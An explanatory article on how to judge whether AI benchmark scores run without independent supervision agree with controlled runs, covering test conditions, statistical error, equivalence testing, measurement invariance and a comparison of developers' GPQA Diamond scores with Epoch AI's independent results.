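# Checking AI capability scores obtained without supervised, standardised conditions

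## What makes two capability scores comparable

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model did on a set of tasks, most often the percentage it got right. The tasks and the rule for scoring the answers make up a benchmark. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside organisations publish their own. Researchers, customers and governments rely on both to judge what a model can do. Many of these scores are unsupervised, meaning that no independent party observed or controlled the test. (This is unrelated to unsupervised learning, a way of training models.) In a controlled run, someone other than the party whose system is being tested observes or enforces conditions that everyone knew in advance.

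The obvious way to check an unsupervised result is to compare it with a controlled run, but usually there is no second score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported anything for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. In 181 cases several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold takes no account of random variation, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Disagreement in about half the cases is still a lot, and it raises the question of what two scores must share before a difference between them means anything.

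### How a score comes about

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the route from questions to score as a chain of nested functions. For a benchmark $b$ and a model $m$, the score is

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

The expression reads from the inside out. $D_b$ is the dataset, the questions with their reference answers. $P_b$, the prompt specification, turns each question into the text that the model receives, including instructions and any worked examples. $I_b$ is inference, in which the model writes its response under settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into each word), the maximum length and the character sequences that make it stop. $E_b$ finds the answer in the response and marks it. $A_b$ aggregates the marks into one number, often a plain average. These stages also involve smaller choices, such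 as whether an unreadable answer counts as wrong or is left out of the total.

A capability score depends on both the model and the pipeline used to test it, including the prompt and the marking rule. In the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, a single pipeline choice could move a score by more than 80 percentage points. Anyone who has kept the model's raw responses can score them again under a different marking rule, and any difference in the score then comes from the rule alone. Testing a different prompt requires new responses.

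People run even very simple tests differently. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. A script inserts each question into a template, the model writes some reasoning and picks a letter, a search pattern finds the letter, and the score is the share of answers that match the key. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the software libraries in common use and found different prompt wordings and different default temperatures: 0 in one library for models reached over the internet, 0.5 in two others, and 1.0 in a fourth.

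A test of agents, systems that act over many steps, has more parts. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a software project and a description of a fault in it. A harness, also called a scaffold, lets the model open files, edit them and run commands inside an isolated container. After the model stops, the task counts as solved if the altered code passes a test suite. The harness, the tools, the number of steps and the container can all differ between two runs under the same benchmark name. The tasks can differ too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the site of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent tests because scaffold design and sandbox configuration raise separate problems.

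Test conditions are everything that can change a score besides the model and the tasks: the prompt, harness, tools, computing budget, number of attempts, provider (the company whose servers run the model) and grader that decides whether an answer is correct. A score is hard to interpret without knowing these conditions. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that the model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different harnesses.

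### What an exam room supplies

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces benchmarks as "standardized tests" for AI. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what is missing. In a human exam, supervision establishes who is taking it and prevents outside help, while standardisation gives everyone the same materials and time. Each of these conditions has a counterpart for an AI system.

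| Human exam | Source | Counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The right person sits the exam | Supervision | Evidence of which model version answered, with which settings, on whose servers |
| Nobody helps the candidate | Supervision | An isolated environment, with no route to the answers or the grader, and a full record of the run |
| Everyone has the same materials | Standardisation | The same prompt, harness and tools |
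| Everyone has the same time | Standardisation | The same limits on length of output, steps, attempts and spending |

Identity needs checking because a tester who reaches a model over the internet must largely trust the provider about what is running. Epoch AI found that one provider, reached through an intermediary, never received the setting that controls how much OpenAI's open model gpt-oss reasons before it answers. The low, medium and high settings therefore performed alike, and a tester who missed this would have published three scores for what was in effect one system. This kind of information is usually missing. In the public database that Batzner and colleagues maintain, 98% of entries either omit the platform that ran the model or mark it as unknown.

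A capability score can be standardised or supervised without being both. If a developer runs a popular harness on default settings in its own offices, the result is standardised but unsupervised. If an institute watches every step of a test on its own harness, the result is supervised, but it may differ from the developer's score simply because the tools were different. The two scores can be compared only if the conditions match, and a reader also needs some assurance about how a run went before believing its score.

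### Who runs the test

Developers know best how to get good performance out of their own models, but they also choose the settings and which results to publish, and they document little. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 model and benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The developers' entries filled in none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, while the outsiders' entries filled in 16.6%. Developers also print other models' scores beside their own, but *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found that only 8 of 40 sampled technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had rerun the competing models under one setup.

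An outside evaluator with remote access, such as Epoch AI, controls the prompt, the harness and the grading, but not the provider's systems. Epoch AI regards bugs and instabilities in those systems as the biggest source of errors in evaluation. An independent run is therefore only partly controlled, and its score can be too low for reasons unrelated to the model.

Community submitters run a model on their own machine or account and upload the result. The database of Batzner and colleagues accepts these results and labels every record by whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party, or the contributor who supplied the record. An automatic check confirms that the required fields are present and well formed, but it cannot confirm that the run went as described.

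Government institutes can add questions that nobody outside has seen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 did better on its developer's evaluations than on CAISI's, which include non-public benchmarks. The two sets of tests differed, so the gap alone doesn't show that the developer's scores were wrong. In its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI lists its own evaluations and the developer's results as separate sources, which seems the right practice. Official testers also lack a settled method. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

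### Four meanings of "comparable"

Suppose several models each have an unsupervised score $x$ and a controlled score $y$ on nominally the same benchmark. Someone who calls the two sets of scores comparable could mean any of four things.

- Same score: for each model, $y$ equals $x$, give or take a margin too small to matter. (Equivalence tests are the statistical tool for this.)
- Same ranking: whichever model is ahead under one condition is ahead under the other.
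- Same ability measured: success calls on the same skill in both conditions. The strict version is measurement invariance, under which equally able models have the same chance on each question whichever condition they face.
- Convertible scores: one known rule, $y = f(x)$, turns the unsupervised score of any of the models into its controlled score.

If the scores agree for every model, the rankings also agree, apart from near-ties, and no conversion is needed. A conversion rule that always gives a higher $y$ for a higher $x$ also preserves the ranking. But a shared ranking doesn't imply that the scores agree, because models can keep the same order while their scores and the gaps between them change. Equal scores also don't establish that the test measured the same ability. For example, a model could lose five points to a tight length limit and gain five by finding answers online.

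An older experiment with image classifiers shows the claims separating. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, then the leading benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the claim of equal scores failed badly. The order of the models hardly changed. A straight line also converted old accuracies into new ones:

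$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

The best model on the old test scored 82.9%. The rule predicts that it would score 71.8% on the new test, and it scored 72.2%. The rule only works within a limited range. For Fisher vectors, a method older than the neural networks in the comparison, it predicts 18.8%, but the measured score was 24.1%. The order of the top models also changed between the tests. The best model on the old test came third on the new one and the fourth came first, with both scoring 72.2% after rounding.

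Rankings are less dependable with language models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the questions lowered scores significantly but left rankings relatively stable, as with the image classifiers. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that small rewordings that kept the meaning were enough to change rankings significantly. The results may differ partly because of how far apart the models' scores were. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values rather than capability, makes this point about an earlier study whose models differed by a median of 0.3 percentage points, so that almost any disturbance would swap models with adjacent ranks. Recht and colleagues' classifiers ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test, which made their order hard to change. A claim that "the ranking held" therefore means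 little without the spread of the scores.

The *GYROval* results also separate ranking from ability. The models kept the same order when conditions changed, but the score levels shifted and measurement invariance failed. This kind of claim is hard even to state for many benchmarks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that, of 445 benchmarks reviewed, around half aim to measure abstract things such as reasoning without clearly defining them. Two runs of such a test can produce identical scores while it remains unclear what those scores measure.

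### Splitting a difference into its parts

When an unsupervised score and a controlled score for the same model disagree, the difference has four possible sources:

$$\text{unsupervised} - \text{controlled} = \text{assistance} + \text{contamination} + \text{conditions} + \text{chance}$$

Assistance is help during the test that the rules do not allow, whether from a person, another system, the harness or material found online. Contamination is exposure to the test's own questions or answers. It is training contamination if they were in the model's training data, and run-time contamination if the model encounters them during the test, for instance when an agent searching the web opens a page that reproduces the dataset. Such a page is also forbidden help, but it is counted only as contamination. The conditions term covers permitted differences, such as those in prompt, tools and budget. Chance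 covers the variation that remains when nothing else changes. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on 198 questions.

Any of the terms can be negative. An unsupervised run through a faulty provider may score below the controlled one, and a negative conditions term can hide a positive assistance term. Whether something counts as assistance or as a condition also depends on the rules of the test. For example, a second attempt is a condition if the rules permit it and assistance if they forbid it. If nobody wrote the rules down, there may be no correct classification.

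The parts of a score difference can also interact. In an invented test of 100 questions whose answers have leaked onto the web, a model without a browser gets 60 right. With a browser but with the leaked pages blocked, it gets 63, because ordinary searching helps a little. With the pages open, it gets 71. If the unsupervised run had the browser and the open pages and the controlled run had neither, the difference is 11 points. Blocking the pages first and then removing the browser attributes 8 points to contamination and 3 to conditions. Removing the browser first attributes all 11 to conditions, because the model can no longer open the leaked pages. The shares depend on the order, so anyone who reports them has to give the order as well.

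A single pair of scores gives only the total difference. Recht and colleagues faced a similar problem when they split the drop in accuracy between an old test and a new one into the effect of tuning models on the old test, the effect of a change in the images, and sampling error. They could not separate the first two effects for one classifier, but they could learn more by comparing many. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test. They lost less than earlier models, and the researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

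Rerunning a test on the same questions does not remove the effect of training contamination. Suppose a model would get 60% on fresh questions but gets 75% in an unsupervised run because it saw the answers in training. It would also get 75% in a perfectly controlled run, with no browser and a supervisor watching, so the extra 15 points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Close agreement between the runs is therefore evidence against assistance and run-time contamination, unless something else offset them, but it is no evidence about training contamination. Practice on similar tasks also affects both runs, even if the model never saw the actual questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) point out in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that models differ in how much they have trained on the kind of task being tested, which can change their rankings.

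The difference between two scores can reflect training contamination only if one of the tests uses questions the model has not seen. NIST has started a programme that withholds test data from the models in advance, at first for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which also affects the difference between the scores. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, a drop of more than ten points was better explained by harder pictures than by models having been fitted to the old test.

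## Statistics for deciding whether two sets of scores agree

Chance is the part of a score difference to estimate first, because a gap that chance alone could easily produce needs no other explanation. The usual measure is the standard error, roughly the distance by which a score would typically miss its long-run average if the tester repeated the whole procedure many times. When each of $n$ answers is simply right or wrong and the model gets a fraction $p$ of them right,

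$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 84.5% from one pass through the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. About 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 5 points, of the average. A second test with different questions of the same kind could therefore produce a score several points away from the first, even if nobody did anything wrong.

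### Variation between questions and between runs

That 2.6 mixes two kinds of luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might have written. Another draw might have been easier, and the same model might also answer the same question differently next time. Suppose the model answers each question $K$ times. Let $x$ be its long-run success rate on a question and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its marks around that rate. Then

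$$SE^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance in success rate across questions, and $\text{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding answers per question shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

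Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives the same answer, as a shortcut for removing noise, because it changes what the test measures. In one of his examples, a model's average score on true/false questions rises from 67% at the normal temperature to 75% at zero, because the model now always gives the more likely answer, even if it was only slightly more likely. Lowering the temperature may also shift the noise from one source to another without reducing the total. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that total noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from differences between repeated answers at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2.

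The simple formula can also badly understate the standard error, because it assumes that questions are independent. MGSM, for example, contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled.

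The formula is also unreliable for small tests. It gives a model that gets 30 out of 30 a standard error of zero, which is absurd. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against error bars of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. GPQA Diamond is about that small, so calculations with its scores are approximate. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

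### Pairing the runs question by question

Suppose one model takes the same test twice, once unsupervised and once under control. Treating the two scores as unrelated wastes information, because a hard question is hard in both runs. A paired analysis subtracts the marks question by question and works out the standard error of those differences. In Miller's notation,

$$SE^2_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}$$

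where $A$ and $B$ are the two runs, each $\sigma^2$ is now an average over questions, and $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two success rates. If the change of conditions has no effect on any question, $\omega^2$ is zero and the difficulty of the questions drops out entirely. Only the variation between repeated answers is left, and the tester can shrink that by asking again.

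Suppose two runs each answer 168 of the 198 questions correctly, with 10 questions right only in the first run and another 10 right only in the second. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.6 percentage points. Pairing the results by question reduces it to $\sqrt{20}/198$, or 2.3 points. The paired figure depends on how many questions only one run got right, and the test's difficulty affects it only through that number.

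Pairing and repetition reduce noise most when used together. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The standard error of the difference is 6 points without pairing, about 4 with either pairing or averaging over repeated answers, and 1 to 2 with both. Using both lowers the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Across a large collection of model pairs, Wang found that variation between repeated answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did, so averaging over repeats is often worthwhile.

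Miller has a similar example with 198 questions, in which ten answers per question instead of one lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The correlation of 0.5 that he assumes between the two models actually gives 12.9 and 6.8. The slip doesn't affect his recommendation.)

All of this requires the score for each question, which people who publish a total rarely provide. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 public claims that a compressed model, stored at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None came with question-level results for the tasks behind it. Totals alone can hide differences between models. Of the 1,707 pairs of results Singh collected, 145 had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

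### Why "no significant difference" does not establish agreement

OpenAI reported a score of 85.7% for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test itself and got 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference of 1.2 points is 0.55 standard errors. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big 59% of the time, so Epoch AI found no significant difference.

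That result is weaker than it sounds. With a standard error of 2.2, the same test would have passed any reported score from about 80.2% to 88.8%, so a developer could have added four points to the true score without failing it. A less thorough check widens this range, which is the opposite of what a test of agreement should do. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no true difference. The study may have been too small to detect one.

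The same mistake is easy to make with rankings. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This doesn't show that the models in those pairs are equally good.

An equivalence test turns the burden of proof around. The tester first chooses a margin $m$, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to rule out differences that large. The standard version is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". With $d$ for the observed difference, and for samples large enough to use the normal distribution, it requires both

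$$\frac{d+m}{SE} \geq 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d-m}{SE} \leq -1.645$$

The left-hand condition rules out a true difference of $-m$ or lower, and the right-hand condition rules out $+m$ or higher. Each has a 5% risk of error. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645 \times SE$, lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

For GPT-5 the interval is $1.2 \pm 1.645 \times 2.2$, or about −2.4 to 4.8 points. With a margin of 5 points the two ratios are 2.82 and −1.73, so the data support agreement. With a margin of 3 points they are 1.91 and −0.82, and the test fails on the upper side. In that case the scores are neither significantly different nor demonstrably close, so the result is inconclusive.

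This calculation treats the reported 85.7% as exact, although OpenAI's run must also have had some noise. If its standard error were also 2.2 and independent of Epoch AI's, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 and the interval would run from −3.9 to 6.3, which would no longer support agreement within 5 points. Both parties presumably used the same questions, so a paired analysis might bring the standard error below 2.2, but the published totals are not enough to tell.

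### Choosing the margin

Researchers need to choose the margin, and justify it, before they see the results. A margin of 5 points has little value if someone picks it after seeing an interval that ends at 4.8. In medicine, there is sometimes a good reason for a particular margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain rated on a 100 mm scale, where 9 mm is the point at which patients describe themselves as slightly better rather than the same. Benchmark scores have no such reference point. A sensible margin would probably depend on the decision at stake, such as whether a model crosses a threshold that triggers extra precautions.

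Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing an equivalence margin should use the smallest difference their study has enough data to detect. That seems a poor rule for checking capability scores, since a tester who ran fewer questions would get a wider margin. In practice, many people don't set a margin at all. In Singh's audit, none of the 16 equivalence claims had a margin stated in advance.

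A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 points between the languages. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test, but four of them still differed significantly between languages in a paired comparison, by at most 4.8 points. Both findings are correct, but 10 points is a wide margin, so passing the test does not rule out a 4-point gap, which may matter to some readers.

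### How many questions agreement takes

Narrow margins are expensive. Power is the probability that a test succeeds when it should, and 80% is a common target. Following Lakens's formula, if the true difference is zero and the two conditions use independent samples of questions, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha = 1.645$ reflects the 5% risk of error in each one-sided test. The 20% risk of missing real agreement splits into 10% on each side, which gives $z_{\beta/2} = 1.282$. For a model at 85% accuracy and a margin of 2 points,

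$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.02^2} \approx 5{,}460$$

Showing that two scores agree within 2 points takes about 5,500 questions per condition if the true difference is zero, and nearly 16,000 if it is 1 point. With only 198 questions per condition, the narrowest margin that gives 80% power is about 10.5 points.

Pairing brings the number down. If the two runs disagree on a tenth of the questions, about 2,140 questions are enough, each answered once under both conditions. Singh estimates that pairing reduces the requirement by a factor of between 2.3 and 14.7, depending on the benchmark. (The question counts in Singh's own tables are too low. The formula behind them does not split the risk between the two sides, so they give about 60% power instead of 80%. The factors are unaffected.)

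Researchers who do these calculations beforehand sometimes find that they cannot run the test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the American law school admission test, used a margin of 2 points. It tested for equivalence only on a collection of 1,037 questions, because the official test's 77 questions were too few for a margin that narrow.

### Limits of agreement and the trouble with correlation

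With scores for several models under both conditions, it is natural to compute a correlation. In this invented example the correlation is 0.996:

| Model | Controlled | Unsupervised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| 2 | 60 | 67 | +7 |
| 3 | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| 4 | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| 5 | 90 | 98 | +8 |

Yet every unsupervised score is too high, by 6 points on average. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so adding a constant to one set of scores leaves it unchanged. It also tends to rise when the models differ widely in ability. In one real case, the rebuilt ImageNet test, scores followed a line closely but fell by more than ten points.

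The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a better summary in 1986, for doctors who wanted to know whether a new instrument could replace an old one. Their method looks at the differences themselves. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, the limits of agreement are

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\, s_d$$

About 95% of differences should fall between the limits if they are roughly normally distributed. In the table, the average difference is 6 points and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the limits are 2.9 and 9.1 points. Someone who has only an unsupervised score for a sixth, similar model can expect it to be between about 3 and 9 points too high. For the seven models in Epoch AI's comparison whose developers had reported a score, the limits are about −0.8 and 3.1, although seven models are too few to estimate them precisely.

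Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. The plot shows whether the offset changes with ability, which is likely near the top of a benchmark, where scores have little room to rise. An average difference of zero doesn't guarantee agreement, since one model may have gained ten points and another lost ten. Wide limits of agreement would reveal this, but an equivalence test on the average would miss it.

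The limits include ordinary noise, so they need a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument*, the study that cited Messing, uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Any spread in that comparison comes from chance. If the limits for unsupervised against controlled runs are no wider than those for two sets of controlled runs, and both centre on zero, the change of conditions has had no visible effect on the scores.

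### When only some questions become easier

Totals can't show where extra points came from. In another invented example, equally able models answer six questions under both conditions. The answers to two of the questions are easy to find online.

| Question | Searchable | Right, controlled | Right, unsupervised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 2 | No | 70% | 71% | +1 |
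| 3 | No | 50% | 49% | −1 |
| 4 | No | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 84% | +24 |
| 6 | Yes | 40% | 76% | +36 |

The average rises from 56.7% to 66.7%. If the models had been more capable in the unsupervised runs, questions 1 to 4 should also have become easier. They didn't, so a 10-point gain in ability is a poor explanation.

Psychologists call this pattern differential item functioning: test-takers of equal ability have different chances on a question depending on the condition or group they belong to. A common model of a test makes the idea exact. It gives the probability of a right answer to question $i$ as

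$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ describes how sharply success depends on ability. If every $a_i$ and $b_i$ is the same in both conditions, the test has measurement invariance. In the table, searching has lowered $b_5$ and $b_6$ and left the rest alone.

In *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of invariance between tests taken with and without proctoring, meaning supervision in the room or by camera. Configural invariance requires only that the same kind of measurement model fits both conditions. Metric invariance also requires each question to track ability equally strongly in both, and scalar invariance further requires each question to be equally hard relative to the others. Without scalar invariance, a difference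 between average scores is ambiguous. Questions whose answers can be looked up should violate scalar invariance by looking easier without supervision. Scherrer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 8 of 30 questions functioned differently between conditions. Some were easier for supervised people and others for unsupervised people, which is evidence against cheating across the whole test.

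This method detects only questions whose difficulty has changed relative to the others, so it cannot distinguish greater ability from help that makes every question easier by a similar amount, as a leaked answer key for the entire test could. A positive result also does not identify the cause. For example, a calculator that the rules permit in only one condition would make the arithmetic questions easier relative to the others.

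### Linking two scales through shared questions

Sometimes the controlled test can reuse few or none of the original questions. Educational testers compare scores from different versions of an exam by linking the scales through questions that appear in both. Suppose two tests of 100 questions have 20 in common. One group of models takes the first test and averages 72, and another group takes the second and averages 66. If both groups average 14 on the shared questions, they seem equally able, and the 6-point gap is probably because the rest of the second test is harder. If the second group averages only 12 on them, some of the gap is probably because its models are weaker.

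The fuller version estimates the difficulty of each shared question separately on scales $X$ and $Y$ and looks for the line that matches them:

$$\theta_Y = k\,\theta_X + c, \qquad k = \frac{s_Y}{s_X}, \qquad c = \bar{b}_Y - k\,\bar{b}_X$$

Here $\bar{b}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shared questions' difficulties on each scale. The same line converts any model's ability from one scale to the other.

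Linking fails if the shared questions have become easier or harder for one group for reasons other than ability. Suppose the answers to the 20 shared questions are online, so the unsupervised group gets 17 right instead of 14. The three extra correct answers would be treated as greater ability, which would inflate every converted score. A check for differential item functioning can remove a few bad questions, but it needs a majority of sound ones to compare them with. Old public questions are therefore a risky link between supervised and unsupervised scores.

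Benchmarks with no questions in common can still be linked through models that have taken more than one of them. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) placed 148 benchmarks on one scale using scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve giving the expected score at each level of ability. Only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Another difficulty was that many models score near zero on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and near 100% on the easier MATH-500, where it is hard to tell how far apart two models are. The developers had also used different testing protocols, so as a check Lin and Lin repeated their analysis without 38 benchmarks with conflicting protocols.

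*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the framework behind Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, takes a similar approach and reports that the choice of reference benchmark barely changes the estimates. This stability supports the calculation but does not guard against inflated input scores. The paper therefore compares each model's estimated ability on benchmarks for which leading developers publish results with its estimated ability on the rest. Consistently higher estimates on the first group would suggest that developers had tuned their models to those benchmarks or had chosen which scores to release.

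### One model as the test-taker

Most of these methods were developed for samples of people. A study of supervised exams tests a few hundred students to learn about students in general, and its standard error estimates how much the result would vary with a different sample of students. When a tester gives one model a test twice, the tester samples questions and runs rather than test-takers, and the result applies to that version of the model with those settings.

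People remember test questions, so a second sitting is never quite like the first, and researchers often have to assign different people to each condition. Wang points out that a model, by contrast, can produce fresh, independent answers to the same question any number of times. Each model can therefore serve as its own comparison, as long as nothing carries over between runs and the provider doesn't change the model between them.

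Whether two sets of scores agree can also depend on which kind of accuracy is being compared. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the only noise is variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe.

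The narrower target is enough for checking whether a published score holds up on the same questions. Under Wang's approximation, the run-to-run variance of the difference between two single answers is about $p(1-p)$ per question. At 85% accuracy, showing agreement within 2 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would then take about 14 answers to each question under each condition, or about 2,800 answers per condition. Independent samples would take 5,460 new questions, but the conclusion from repeated answers would apply only to those 198 questions.

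Some methods also don't work with a single test-taker. A tester can't separate ability from difficulty using one model's answers, because a model that gets 60% could be strong on a hard test or weak on an easy one. Keller and colleagues' proposed statistical model drew on 22 language models, and *AI Cartography* (2026) also estimates its measures of ability from many models' scores. With only one model, a tester can still compare success rates question by question and check whether the gains occur on the searchable questions.

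A thousand runs of GPT-5 can establish very precisely how GPT-5's two scores compare and still give no information about whether another developer's scores are sound. For a claim about developers in general, each model counts as one observation, and models from the same company may not count as separate ones. More runs also don't correct a mistake that all of them share. Epoch AI notes that its comparison would not capture systematic biases in its own method. A bug in the harness would shift all the answers in the same direction, while the standard error would keep shrinking as runs were added.

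## Developers' scores set beside independent runs

Epoch AI has made the cleanest comparison of developers' reported scores with independent results. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had already tested on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and looked up the developer's own score in a paper, a blog post or the model's documentation. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a figure from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The last row of the table therefore compares scores from two outside evaluators.

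| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Standard error | Gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
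| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

The z column gives each gap in standard errors, and the p column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. None of the gaps is close to significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. For GPT-5 alone, the data support agreement within 5 points but not within 3. Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers had a model answer each question many times and submitted the most common answer, which tends to raise scores.

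Without Mistral, six of the seven gaps favour the developer, and the mean gap is 1.1 points. If neither side had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would still occur one time in eight. The mean could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.0 based on Epoch AI's figures.

That last calculation is open to doubt, however, because Epoch AI's standard errors include the luck of which questions are in the test, and that luck cancels if both parties used the same 198 questions. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, less than half what errors of 2 to 3 points should produce. If the standard error is instead estimated from the spread of the gaps, the mean gap is three standard errors above zero. Chance would put the mean that far from zero only about 2% of the time. Seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the results look more like a small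 difference in the developers' favour than no difference.

### Rebuilding the conditions for an agent score

Agent tests have many more conditions to match than multiple-choice tests. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes what it took to match them for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had published scores for the model working with tools but had not disclosed the tools or the harness. As far as Mavrin knew, nobody had reproduced the scores.

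Mavrin began with public logs from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They showed 860 attempts to call apply_patch, an editing tool that the harness didn't have. He attributed these calls to the model's training rather than to random error. He added a tool of that name, borrowed from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the failures stopped.

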